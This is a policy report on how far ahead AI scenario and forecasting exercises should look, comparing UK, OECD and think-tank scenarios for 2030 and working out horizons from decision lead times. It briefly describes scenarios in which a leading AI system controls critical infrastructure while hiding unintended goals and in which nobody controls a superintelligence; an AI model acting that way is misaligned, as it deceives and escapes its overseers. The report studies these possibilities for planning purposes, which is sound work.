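# Choosing time horizons for scenario and forecasting exercises about transformative AI

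## What a time horizon means in an AI scenario or forecast

Governments, research institutes and companies regularly try to describe the future of artificial intelligence (AI) to help people plan for it. Some ask experts for probabilities, some write contrasting stories about a single year, and some have officials play through a crisis. In this report, an exercise is any organised attempt of this kind, and the people running one must decide how far ahead to look. An exercise's horizon is the time from when it is made to the last date it describes. If it describes the world in one calendar year, such as 2030, that year is its target year.

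How far ahead it makes sense to look depends a good deal on the sort of claim the exercise makes. For example, "model X will score 90% on test Y by March" is a different sort of claim from "by 2030 AI can do most tasks of a remote worker".

The first is a model-level statement, a claim about a named model, a release date or a score on a benchmark (a standard test developers use to compare their models). Anyone can look up the score in March, but by then a newer model may have made it uninteresting. A security team that must decide this month which models to test still needs this kind of claim. The second is an outcome-level statement, a claim about what AI can do relative to people, or about its effects on the world, whichever model brings it about. New releases do not make it obsolete in the same way, but it is vaguer, and in 2030 people could reasonably disagree about whether it had come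 true. It paraphrases a scenario in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, which advises the UK government. The report uses outcomes because claims about single models could soon be out of date. An exercise's outcome variables are the quantities and conditions it describes at its target year, such as adoption, employment or control over AI systems.

### Kinds of exercise

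The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* bases the choice of method on the question and how far ahead one wants to look. Four kinds of exercise are common in work on AI.

A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is to happen by a given date. These forecasts come from surveys of experts, platforms that pool many people's estimates, or markets where people bet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main ones. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In 2020, the median date on the platform Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly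 AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) was about 2070. By early 2026, it had moved to about 2033.

A planner can weigh numbers like these against the downsides of acting, and can score them once the date has passed. But the question has to be narrow. Metaculus has to write criteria that somebody can apply, and its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do. Forecasts also depend on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later than for the question about tasks.

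A scenario set describes several different worlds, usually at the same target year, so that planners can test a policy against each. Planners usually start from critical uncertainties, factors that the participants judge both highly important and highly uncertain. In the workshop described in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for policymakers, participants sort factors by importance and certainty, choose two of the critical ones, and make each an axis between opposite outcomes. Crossing the axes gives four worlds. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, use the invented example of a company that mines metals for electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. One axis runs from 20 million to 100 million electric cars sold, the other from an interest rate of −2% to 15%, and the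 planners write a story for each of the four combinations.

A dated narrative instead follows one path and puts dates on the events along it. Scenarios were paths before they were end states. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the idea to Herman Kahn, who at RAND in the 1950s wrote hypothetical sequences of events leading to nuclear war to persuade the US Air Force that many outcomes were possible. In the 1970s, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell described end states without the paths to them. Wack's team, for instance, described two futures for international oil to the year 2000. A path helps show which events would have to come before others and where somebody could still intervene, but its writers have to commit to a date for every event rather than only for the end state.

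A tabletop game gives people roles and has them make decisions as a situation develops. The result is more a record of what the players would do than a picture of the future. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. So even a game meant to rehearse decisions depends on a time horizon, whether someone sets one or each player assumes their own.

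### Why scenario sets usually carry no probabilities

People who see a set of scenarios for the first time tend to ask which one is most likely. Scenario writers usually leave that out on purpose.

Part of the reason is that probabilities over a list of outcomes have to add up to one, which works only if the outcomes exclude one another and the list is complete. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because nobody can list all the possibilities over a long horizon. Many scenario sets also contain outcomes that don't exclude one another. The UK government's five scenarios for 2030, for example, overlap by design, and the real 2030 could contain pieces of all of them.

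The time horizon also affects how much evidence a forecast can draw on. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a given copper price or interest rate twenty years ahead. A forecaster can still give a number, but the number doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. Derbyshire and colleagues borrow an example in which Miss Julie bets on tennis. For one match, she knows both players' form and history and expects a very close contest. For another, she has never heard of either player. She gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, yet many people would bet on the first and refuse to bet on the second. A 50% estimate for some condition of the world in 2040 is probably more like her estimate for the second match.

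Practitioners also worry, in Millett's summary, that giving a scenario a probability makes it look like a prediction and draws readers' attention to the most likely scenario, although an unlikely one may pose the greatest threat. And teams that can agree on a set of plausible scenarios rarely agree on how likely each one is.

Millett himself supports attaching probabilities to scenarios, with conditions. He writes that across more than 100 projects, executives given scenarios without probabilities favoured the ones that suited their company's culture and wishes. Having to state a probability, he says, made them consider likely futures they disliked and explain their assumptions. At the research institute Battelle, he used a method that covered up to 24 factors. Each factor had two to four possible states in a target year, each state had a starting probability, and software adjusted these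 probabilities for the factors' influence on one another. This shows that probabilities can be used in scenarios, but not that they improve decisions. Millett worked with such methods for decades, and his evidence is his own experience rather than a comparison of results.

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, want the field to stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice, though they call their propositions tentative. That seems sensible for AI. Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a plausible and consequential contingency without first agreeing on its odds.

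With enough old probability forecasts, forecasters can check how accurate those forecasts were at one, three and ten years, and stop looking ahead where they do no better than guesses. Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored this way, so their makers have to justify the horizon differently, usually by the decision the scenarios are meant to inform. The manual from the Government Office for Science sets scenarios at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. According to the manual, models that project past trends assume a fixed system and become unreliable as the system changes.

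### Four lengths of time that share a vocabulary

The time horizon of a scenario or forecasting exercise is easy to confuse with its shelf life, with the interval between reviews, and with a measure of AI ability also called "time horizon."

Shelf life is how long an exercise stays useful after its makers finish it, and it can be shorter than the time horizon. The UK government's first 2030 scenarios date from 2023, which gives them a horizon of seven years, but their replacement appeared in June 2026, after about three.

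The review interval is the time between checks on whether an exercise still holds. A short interval does not imply a short horizon, since a team can review a ten-year exercise every three months. A fixed interval can also prove too long. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, came out in January 2025, and two updates followed that autumn because, as Sarma and colleagues explain, AI capabilities were advancing too fast for a yearly cycle.

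The remaining term, "task horizon", comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's task horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because it requires more reliable success.

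Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled professionals as they attempt most of them. It then runs the AI model on all the tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The task horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

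A task horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a task horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% task horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

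The UK government's scenario report uses "time horizon" both for METR's measure and for how far ahead someone is looking, so a reader who skims could easily confuse the two. Calling METR's measure the "task horizon", and never just the "horizon", avoids the problem.

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Many exercises are about transformative AI. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later users often replaced this with a measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Because these thresholds differ, two exercises about "transformative AI" may be predicting the dates of different events.

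The definition also concerns effects, which are the last of three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first stage, capability, begins when the first system with a given ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second, deployment, begins when widely used products or working routines include that ability. The third, effects on society, begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

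Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right, because one has dated a capability and the other an effect. A fifteen-year gap between the two has precedent. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

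How far the precedent applies to AI is an open question. AI could spread faster because software can be distributed over the internet almost at once, and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but user counts describe the deployment stage and are weak evidence about how soon productivity or employment will change. The fifteen years in the example are a possibility, and a planner who adds a standard lag to a capability date is making a second forecast without noticing.

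Even the date of a capability is uncertain when it is based on a benchmark. When the best systems had a 50% task horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* pointed out that people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. The essay attributes this mostly to limits in what the systems could do, though people may also have been underusing them. METR also cautions that its own tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

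Which stage matters depends on who is planning. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it, so security officials need to watch the capability stage. Labour and education officials can often wait for evidence of economic effects, which gives them more time to observe and adjust.

### The choices, in order

A planner starts by working out how far ahead to look for a given decision. That depends on the decision's lead time, the time from starting to prepare it until it takes effect. If an education ministry needs four years to design a new training course and admit its first students, an exercise that stops after two years will be of little help.

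The next question is how far ahead the evidence can support a forecast, which may be less far than the decision requires. The ministry still has to decide, but it should know which parts of its outlook rest on a record of accurate forecasting and which are included to test the plan.

Then it has to choose what to describe: named models or outcomes, which outcome variables, and at which of the three stages.

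The exercise also needs an end point. This can be a target year or a capability milestone, which is a defined level of AI ability, such as being able to do most of a remote worker's tasks, whenever that happens. An exercise can describe several points along the way as well.

The last choice is when to revise an exercise or plan. The ministry can schedule reviews, and it can also set triggers, which are observations chosen in advance that oblige planners to revise. Sarma and colleagues propose, as one trigger, AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Anyone still planning on a slow timeline would then have to revisit the assumptions behind it.

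## How far ahead published AI exercises look, and why

Several major public exercises on AI describe the world in 2030, including two sets of UK government scenarios made three years apart. Their makers explain in detail how they built the scenarios but say much less about why they chose that year. The UK government comes closest to giving a reason, though it mainly concerns what the scenarios should describe.

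### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026, working with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The scenarios describe outcomes by 2030 rather than advances in individual models because, the office explains, AI is improving so fast that such advances "could soon be outdated". The office particularly wants to show which cognitive tasks people will still do better than AI, and what AI's abilities will lead to in practice.

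The office's own text contains an example of the problem. Its introduction cites METR's estimate that the 50% task horizon of the best models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. An annex still gives a doubling time of about seven months, from research published in 2025. Extending both trends to the middle of 2030 would give task horizons that differ by a factor of several hundred.

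The method goes back to the Government Office for Science's 2023 *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, its first set of scenarios for 2030. The office and more than 70 experts chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that didn't make sense. This process, which foresight researchers call morphological analysis, left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Four of the 2026 scenarios are based on that set, and one is new.

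For 2026, the office kept the uncertainties nearly unchanged, but made the effect on jobs a separate one, since how widely people use AI and what it does to employment are different questions. That gives six:

- capability, or how fast AI improves and where it matches or exceeds people;
- distribution and model access, or how many companies and countries develop the best AI and who can use it;
- security, which covers both human control over AI and its use by criminals and hostile states;
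- adoption, including how much autonomy people give AI systems;
- labour displacement, or whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them;
- global cooperation.

Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of these. The ends of the scale are the lowest and highest outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030, given where things stood in 2026. A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially more capable than in 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. So readers can't directly compare scores from the 2023 and 2026 editions, even though both describe 2030. If the target year were 2035, a capability score of 1 would presumably mean even more capable AI.

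The office groups the five scenarios by how fast AI improves. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, it outperforms experts at nearly all of them, and the leading system controls critical infrastructure while hiding goals that its developers did not intend.

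The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have a capability score of 3, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for labour displacement and Transformation Economy scores 4. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms mostly use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment reaches the level of a recession. A labour ministry couldn't tell which scenario to prepare for from a forecast of AI's abilities alone, even if the forecast were right about every model release up to 2030.

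The scenarios still contain short-term predictions. In Slow Burn, the AI market has a correction in 2028, and in Take-Off, AI overtakes experts from 2029. Readers can check these predictions before 2030, and a wrong one could make a scenario look outdated even if its description of 2030 still holds.

### What the UK scenarios leave out

The office gives no likelihoods, which it treats as outside the report's scope. It also leaves out any response by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. The assumption that the government does not respond becomes less realistic the further ahead a scenario looks, and it is hard to maintain even for four years. In Augmented Growth, for instance, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI systems. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario seems to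 include some British policy.

Each scenario ends with a few paragraphs on how it might develop towards 2040, with a warning that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over that period. These paragraphs contain much of the slower change. In Transformation Economy, large numbers of people lose their jobs from 2029. The outlook to 2040 then covers workers' gradual move into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, and the large-scale automation of physical work. A ministry planning pensions or training would probably care most about this outlook, although it is the shortest and least certain part of the scenario.

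The scenarios' common target year was a useful starting point for the UK's health ministry, but the ministry had to change both the horizon and the question before it could use them. According to a Government Office for Science case study, it took the three scenarios with the most capable AI and extended each further into the future to see how the health and care system would cope under more extreme conditions. It also assumed that advanced AI would exist, instead of treating AI capability as uncertain, and asked how well the UK would deploy and govern it.

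### Other exercises that look to about 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers less ground than the UK report because it describes what AI can do and leaves out most of its effects. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper rates AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

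Hobbs and colleagues also extend past trends to mid-2030. In the scenario where progress accelerates, they assume that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete comes 10% faster than the one before. They assign no probabilities to their four scenarios and conclude that the evidence, which runs to October 2025, can't rule any of them out. Their methods chapter doesn't explain why they chose 2030. They had already set that date when they wrote the questions for the nine experts they interviewed, so it didn't come from the interviews. They add that the same trajectories could happen on other timescales. Some of the experts expected slow progress to 2030 but thought AI would reach the levels of the fastest scenario in later decades.

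Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, present five dated scenarios in *Advanced AI*, each with two endings. They began with 25 factors that could affect important policy decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. Treating each factor as something that either happens or doesn't gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped similar ones, which left about ten storylines that it later turned into the five scenarios. Both endings of the first two scenarios are set in 2029, while the team's estimates of computing power for an ending called Loss of Control run to 2032.

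The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year because, it says, AI develops so fast that a single year's changes can significantly alter the strategic situation. It does not explain why the scenarios end when they do. Like the UK government, it chose not to give likelihoods.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five possible levels of AI capability in 2030 with two levels of human control and three possibilities for how many developers lead the field. They picked five of the 30 combinations, favouring extreme ones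 because governments tend to neglect them. The five include one scenario in which rival powers each control a superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, and one in which nobody controls the superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota say in a footnote that they chose 2030 "for the sake of this exercise" and could also have chosen 2027 or 2035.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is for companies. It draws on the views of corporate strategy chiefs and other experts to explore how advances in AI and trends in talent could change jobs by 2030, and what those changes would mean for strategy and investment. A horizon of about four years is plausible because strategy and investment decisions have consequences over several years, but the statement of purpose does not explain the choice of 2030.

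| Exercise | Made | Target year | Horizon | What it describes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first edition | 2023, published April 2025 | 2030 | About 7 years | Five scenarios for developments in AI | The statement of scope gives only the year |
| Government Office for Science, second edition | June 2026 | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | About 4 years | Five scenarios for AI's abilities, control, use and effects | Claims about models would soon be outdated |
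| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Evidence to October 2025, published February 2026 | 2030 | 4 to 5 years | Four levels of AI capability | None in the chapter on method |
| Özcan and colleagues, Centre for Future Generations | August 2024 to April 2025, published July 2025 | 2029 for the first two scenarios; estimates for one ending run to 2032 | About 4 to 7 years | Five dated storylines with two endings each | None for the end year; a reason only for going year by year |
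| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for CIGI | Workshop in March 2025, report in 2026 | 2030 | About 5 years | Five national security scenarios | Selected for the exercise; 2027 or 2035 also possible |
| World Economic Forum | 2026 | 2030 | About 4 years | Futures for jobs | None in the statement of purpose |

### Reasons that rest on evidence

Good evidence supports the UK government's reason, that models change fast. But this only justifies describing outcomes and doesn't explain the choice of year, because it would apply equally to 2028 or 2035.

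The Government Office for Science avoids tracking the steps along the way because AI changes so fast, while the Centre for Future Generations describes each year for the same reason. Both choices can make sense, because a department that wants one background for many policies needs something that lasts, while a government that wants to know when it could still intervene needs the sequence of events. The sequence needs more updating, though. The Centre for Future Generations took eight months to get from its first scenarios to the final ones, and in that time it had to update an ending because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had released competitive models. It warns that even one or two months can substantially change the expected path.

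A better argument for 2030 concerns computing power. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers can keep increasing the computing power and data they use to train AI at the current pace until 2030. By then, a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did. Around the same time, limits on electricity supply would probably start to slow the growth. If so, past trends are a better guide to the years before 2030 than to those after it, which makes 2030 a sensible place to stop extrapolating.

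Hobbs and colleagues present this as an uncertainty about AI progress, not as their reason for choosing the target year. It is also a weaker reason for a policy exercise to stop at 2030, because a government may especially want to know what happens once electricity runs short.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue more from the stakes than from the trend. They say that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to have plans ready. This is a reasonable case for including such AI in any exercise that covers the next five years. But they also think it could arrive in as little as one or two years, and officials can't tell from a description of 2030 whether they have one year to prepare or five.

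### Reasons of convenience

Cass-Beggs and da Mota are unusually open that their year is a convention. They think it does little harm, because a different date would only change how likely each level of capability is. That seems right for capability alone, since a superintelligence would be as dangerous in 2027 as in 2035, but it is less convincing once an exercise includes adoption. In their scenario where AI stalls, they expect unprecedented change even if AI never improves beyond its 2026 level, because companies and governments would still be putting it to use. The world would look much as it does now after one year of a stall, but could look very different after nine, even with the same AI.

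A budget or electoral cycle would be a more practical reason for choosing a target year, because it would tie the exercise to dates when decisions must be made. But 2030 fits the British electoral cycle poorly, since the next general election is due by August 2029 and the target year falls in the following parliament. Neither the UK report's design principles nor the OECD paper's chapter on method mentions such a cycle.

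Comparability is probably the best of the convenient reasons for choosing 2030. Because so many exercises describe that year, readers can see where they disagree. Hobbs and colleagues consider it plausible that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it was in late 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include a similar stall, but call it unlikely and use it to mark the edge of the range. The Government Office for Science, writing a few months after the OECD paper came out, doesn't include a stall, and even its slowest scenario has substantially better AI than in 2026. If each had chosen a different year, readers would find it much harder to tell whether they disagreed about AI or were just describing different dates.

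The agreement on 2030 is not good evidence that it is the right year, because the people behind these exercises know one another's work well. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on or reviewed the 2026 UK scenarios and contributed to those of the Centre for Future Generations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota belonged to the Centre's expert group, and Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD. One of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed works at the AI Security Institute, which helped make the UK scenarios. The OECD says its paper also contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. These exchanges probably improve the scenarios, but they also make it easy for people to carry a target year from one exercise to the next without re-examining it.

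### A fixed year with a shrinking horizon

The second UK edition kept the target year of the first, so its horizon was about four years instead of seven. AI had changed enough between the two editions to need a new set of scenarios.

The second edition therefore falls short of the five-year minimum in the office's own manual, unless its short outlook to 2040 counts. If the office kept the 2030 horizon and took another three years to replace the current set, the next edition's horizon would be one year away.

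Slow publication shortens the horizon further for everyone outside the team. The first UK scenarios came out in April 2025, when less than six of the seven years they covered remained. Cass-Beggs and da Mota held their workshop in March 2025 and published in 2026, and the delay left their report inconsistent about when a stall would begin. In one table, a stall means that AI in 2030 resembles AI in 2025, while the text discusses AI that stops improving in 2026.

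The meaning of "by 2030" also matters more as the horizon shrinks. From June 2026, the start of 2030 is three and a half years away and the end is four and a half. That one-year difference would hardly matter in a twenty-year scenario, but in Transformation Economy, where AI becomes able to do most remote work in 2029, it could mean that companies have had two years to replace staff instead of one.

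Planners can keep a horizon from shrinking over time by fixing its length instead of its end year. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* covers the next 36 months. Despite its title, it projects what AI will be able to do rather than offering full scenarios, and one chapter sets out what should trigger updates and how often they should happen. If each new edition also covers 36 months, the horizon will stay the same length.

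The disadvantage is that the end date changes every time, which makes it harder to see how expectations have shifted. The two UK editions both cover 2030, so a reader can compare what officials expected of that year in 2023 with what they expected in 2026. A government that wants both benefits could keep 2030 for comparison and add a later year, described in equal detail.

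## Working out the shortest useful horizon from the decision

How far past 2030 a government should look depends on what it has to decide. It has to look at least as far as the decision's lead time, and further if it also wants to know whether the decision is working. That gives a simple minimum:

> shortest useful horizon = time to decide + time to implement + time until effects show

The time to decide runs from the start of work on a decision to a formal commitment, such as a vote or a signed contract. The time to implement runs from that commitment until the decision takes effect, for example when companies must obey a new law or students start a new course. These two periods together make up the lead time. The time until effects show runs from when the decision takes effect until somebody can tell whether it is achieving its purpose.

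The sum assumes that work on the decision starts as soon as the exercise is finished. If officials start a year later, the horizon needs to be a year longer. When two tasks run at the same time, only the slower one counts toward the sum.

### A law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so deciding took about three years and three months. Many of its duties concern high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The lead time from proposal to application is therefore about six years and seven months for stand-alone systems and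 seven years and three months for AI built into products.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the act, says that the technical standards that help companies comply and the national arrangements for supervision were both late. A planner who trusted the official date in 2024 would have set the horizon for stand-alone systems 16 months too short. It seems wise to add a margin to any official timetable.

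The effects may take longer still. Soares (2026) explained in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, before legislators had settled the final text, that the duties aren't retroactive. Systems already on the market only have to comply if their makers change them significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, told Soares that hiring software sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. So the law's effect on hiring depends partly on how quickly employers replace old software. The end of 2030 is nearly ten years after the act was proposed.

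An exercise begun in April 2021 with a two-year horizon would have ended in April 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation and ChatGPT had been out for about five months. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to the Commission's proposal. Participants in an exercise with a longer horizon probably wouldn't have predicted ChatGPT either, but they could have asked how the law would treat AI that has no single purpose, a useful question for a law that would apply in the late 2020s.

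If the EU began a comparable law in October 2026 and took equally long, the duties would start in about May 2033, so an exercise that stops at 2030 would be too short.

One law is weak evidence about laws in general, and the EU can move faster. The European Commission proposed amending the act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and the amendment entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. Even counting from the Commission's proposal, the ban's lead time is little more than a year, so a two-year horizon covers it.

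The horizon also depends on the starting point. A company that sells hiring software can count from October 2026 rather than 2021. It then has 14 months until the duties for stand-alone systems begin, and a two-year exercise can help it prepare. Legislators would learn very little from the same exercise about whether the duties suit the AI of the 2030s.

### A data centre and its power connection

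Suppose a government starts planning a public data centre in January 2027 and needs a year to choose the site and approve the funding. Construction then takes two years and the grid connection takes five. These durations are invented, and real ones vary widely by location, but a grid connection can easily take longer than construction where the local network has no spare capacity.

The builders and the grid company can both start in January 2028. The building is ready in January 2030, but the data centre can't run at full power until January 2033. After another year of operation, the government can see whether researchers and public services use the data centre as much as expected. The total is seven years, with one to decide, five to implement and one for effects. The two years of construction fall within the five years of implementation, so adding them would count them twice.

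If the government could generate enough power on site, construction would become the slower task and the total would fall to four years, which is still twice as long as a two-year exercise covers. In either case, the government needs a rough estimate of demand for computing power in the 2030s, and a forecast of next year's models is a poor guide to that.

### Training doctors

In the UK, a medical degree normally takes five years, the foundation programme after it takes two, and training as a general practitioner (GP) takes at least three more. Suppose the health ministry starts work in autumn 2026 on a plan for extra student places, takes a year to decide, and gives medical schools another year to prepare. The first extra students would start in autumn 2028 and become GPs in 2038. The lead time is two years, but the plan wouldn't add any GPs for another ten.

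A two-year horizon would end around the time these students attend their first lecture. The UK's scenarios for 2030 would end while the students are still at medical school.

The ministry has to decide the total number of students in 2026, but it can wait several years before deciding how many of them to train in, say, radiology, where AI might change the work more than in general practice. Future GPs and hospital specialists take the same degree and foundation programme, so these students would choose a specialty around 2035. Splitting a decision this way lets planners make part of it with a shorter horizon and better evidence.

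| Decision | Time to decide | Time to implement | Time until effects show | Shortest useful horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 4 months | About 3 years for older systems in public authorities | Nearly 10 years |
| EU ban on AI systems that generate nude images | 8 months | 4 months | Not yet known | Just over 1 year, plus the time until effects show |
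| Public data centre (invented durations) | 1 year | 5 years | 1 year | 7 years |
| Extra places for future GPs (invented time to decide and implement) | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 12 years |

These are minimums. A GP who qualifies in 2038 may work into the 2070s, and nobody can say much about AI that far ahead. For a commitment this long, the ministry should probably focus more on how easily it could adapt, for example by retraining doctors, than on adding decades to the horizon.

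### How the UK health department extended the national scenarios

The UK's health department extended the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off past 2030 without first forecasting how capable AI would be. According to a case study from the Government Office for Science, the department took the advanced AI in those scenarios as given.

The department kept four of the other uncertainties (access, security, adoption and global cooperation) and redefined them for its own field. For example, access became whether the health and care system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale, and global cooperation came to include whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad. Labour displacement is missing from the case study's list of uncertainties, but the department examined effects on the workforce in every scenario. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators,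 academics and people in the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

Taking AI capability as given makes a longer horizon more manageable. The department could ask what hospitals and care homes would do with very good AI, and what might go wrong, without having to work out how good AI would be in 2035.

The case study gives no end year for the extended scenarios and doesn't mention lead times. The sum could supply that year, which would differ by decision. For software that hospitals will buy in 2027 and can evaluate by 2029, the original 2030 scenarios seem to extend far enough. For the extra GPs, the department would need scenarios that extend to 2038.

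Other exercises on English health care have looked further than 2030. PIRU's *Previous programmes* lists a set of 20-year scenarios that the research unit developed with the same department. The Future State Programme's *The Future State of Health and Healthcare in 2035*, which Wes Streeting commissioned as health secretary, describes how seven technologies could reshape the National Health Service. A 20-year horizon easily covers the training of a GP, but a student who starts in 2028 would still be in training in 2035.

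The department left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which AI progress slows. This is reasonable for finding out where very capable AI would strain the health system, but the remaining scenarios would be a poor test of a plan to train fewer doctors because AI will do some of their work. If AI then did less of that work than expected, the ministry would need about ten years to train the missing GPs, so Slow Burn may be the most important of the five scenarios for that decision.

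### Policies that depend on timing and policies that don't

Some policies can be chosen without predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on AI timelines. They argue for this sorting in a report mostly drafted by language models, but they don't test it against how past policies performed.

Some investments are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a technology quite unlike today's. For governments, Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. Other policies, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if advanced AI will come soon, while waiting to see how workers fare makes sense only if it will come later.

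Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that work reasonably well on many timelines. Some people would instead plan for advanced AI to arrive early in every case. They argue that the harm could be severe if it comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, while if it comes in 2050, governments that prepared will merely have built some useful institutions early. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but think it can justify almost any amount of spending. Premature regulation can also favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted.

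This is sensible, but timing still matters because expertise and testing facilities also take years to build. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations may not be ready in time, which is a reason to start now with the ones governments can finish quickly.

For policies that do depend on timing, their recommendations vary by field. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building a testing facility too early. Governments should support research and computing infrastructure continuously, because these take years to mature and stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is expensive.

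Labour officials can safely wait for evidence of economic effects only if governments have already built the means to respond. Better unemployment insurance and more capacity for retraining can take years of legislative and administrative work. In Transformation Economy, for example, the large job losses begin in 2029. If a ministry waited for the first signs that year and then needed three years to set up a retraining programme, it would be ready in 2032. If the law and the training providers were already in place, it might need only a few months.

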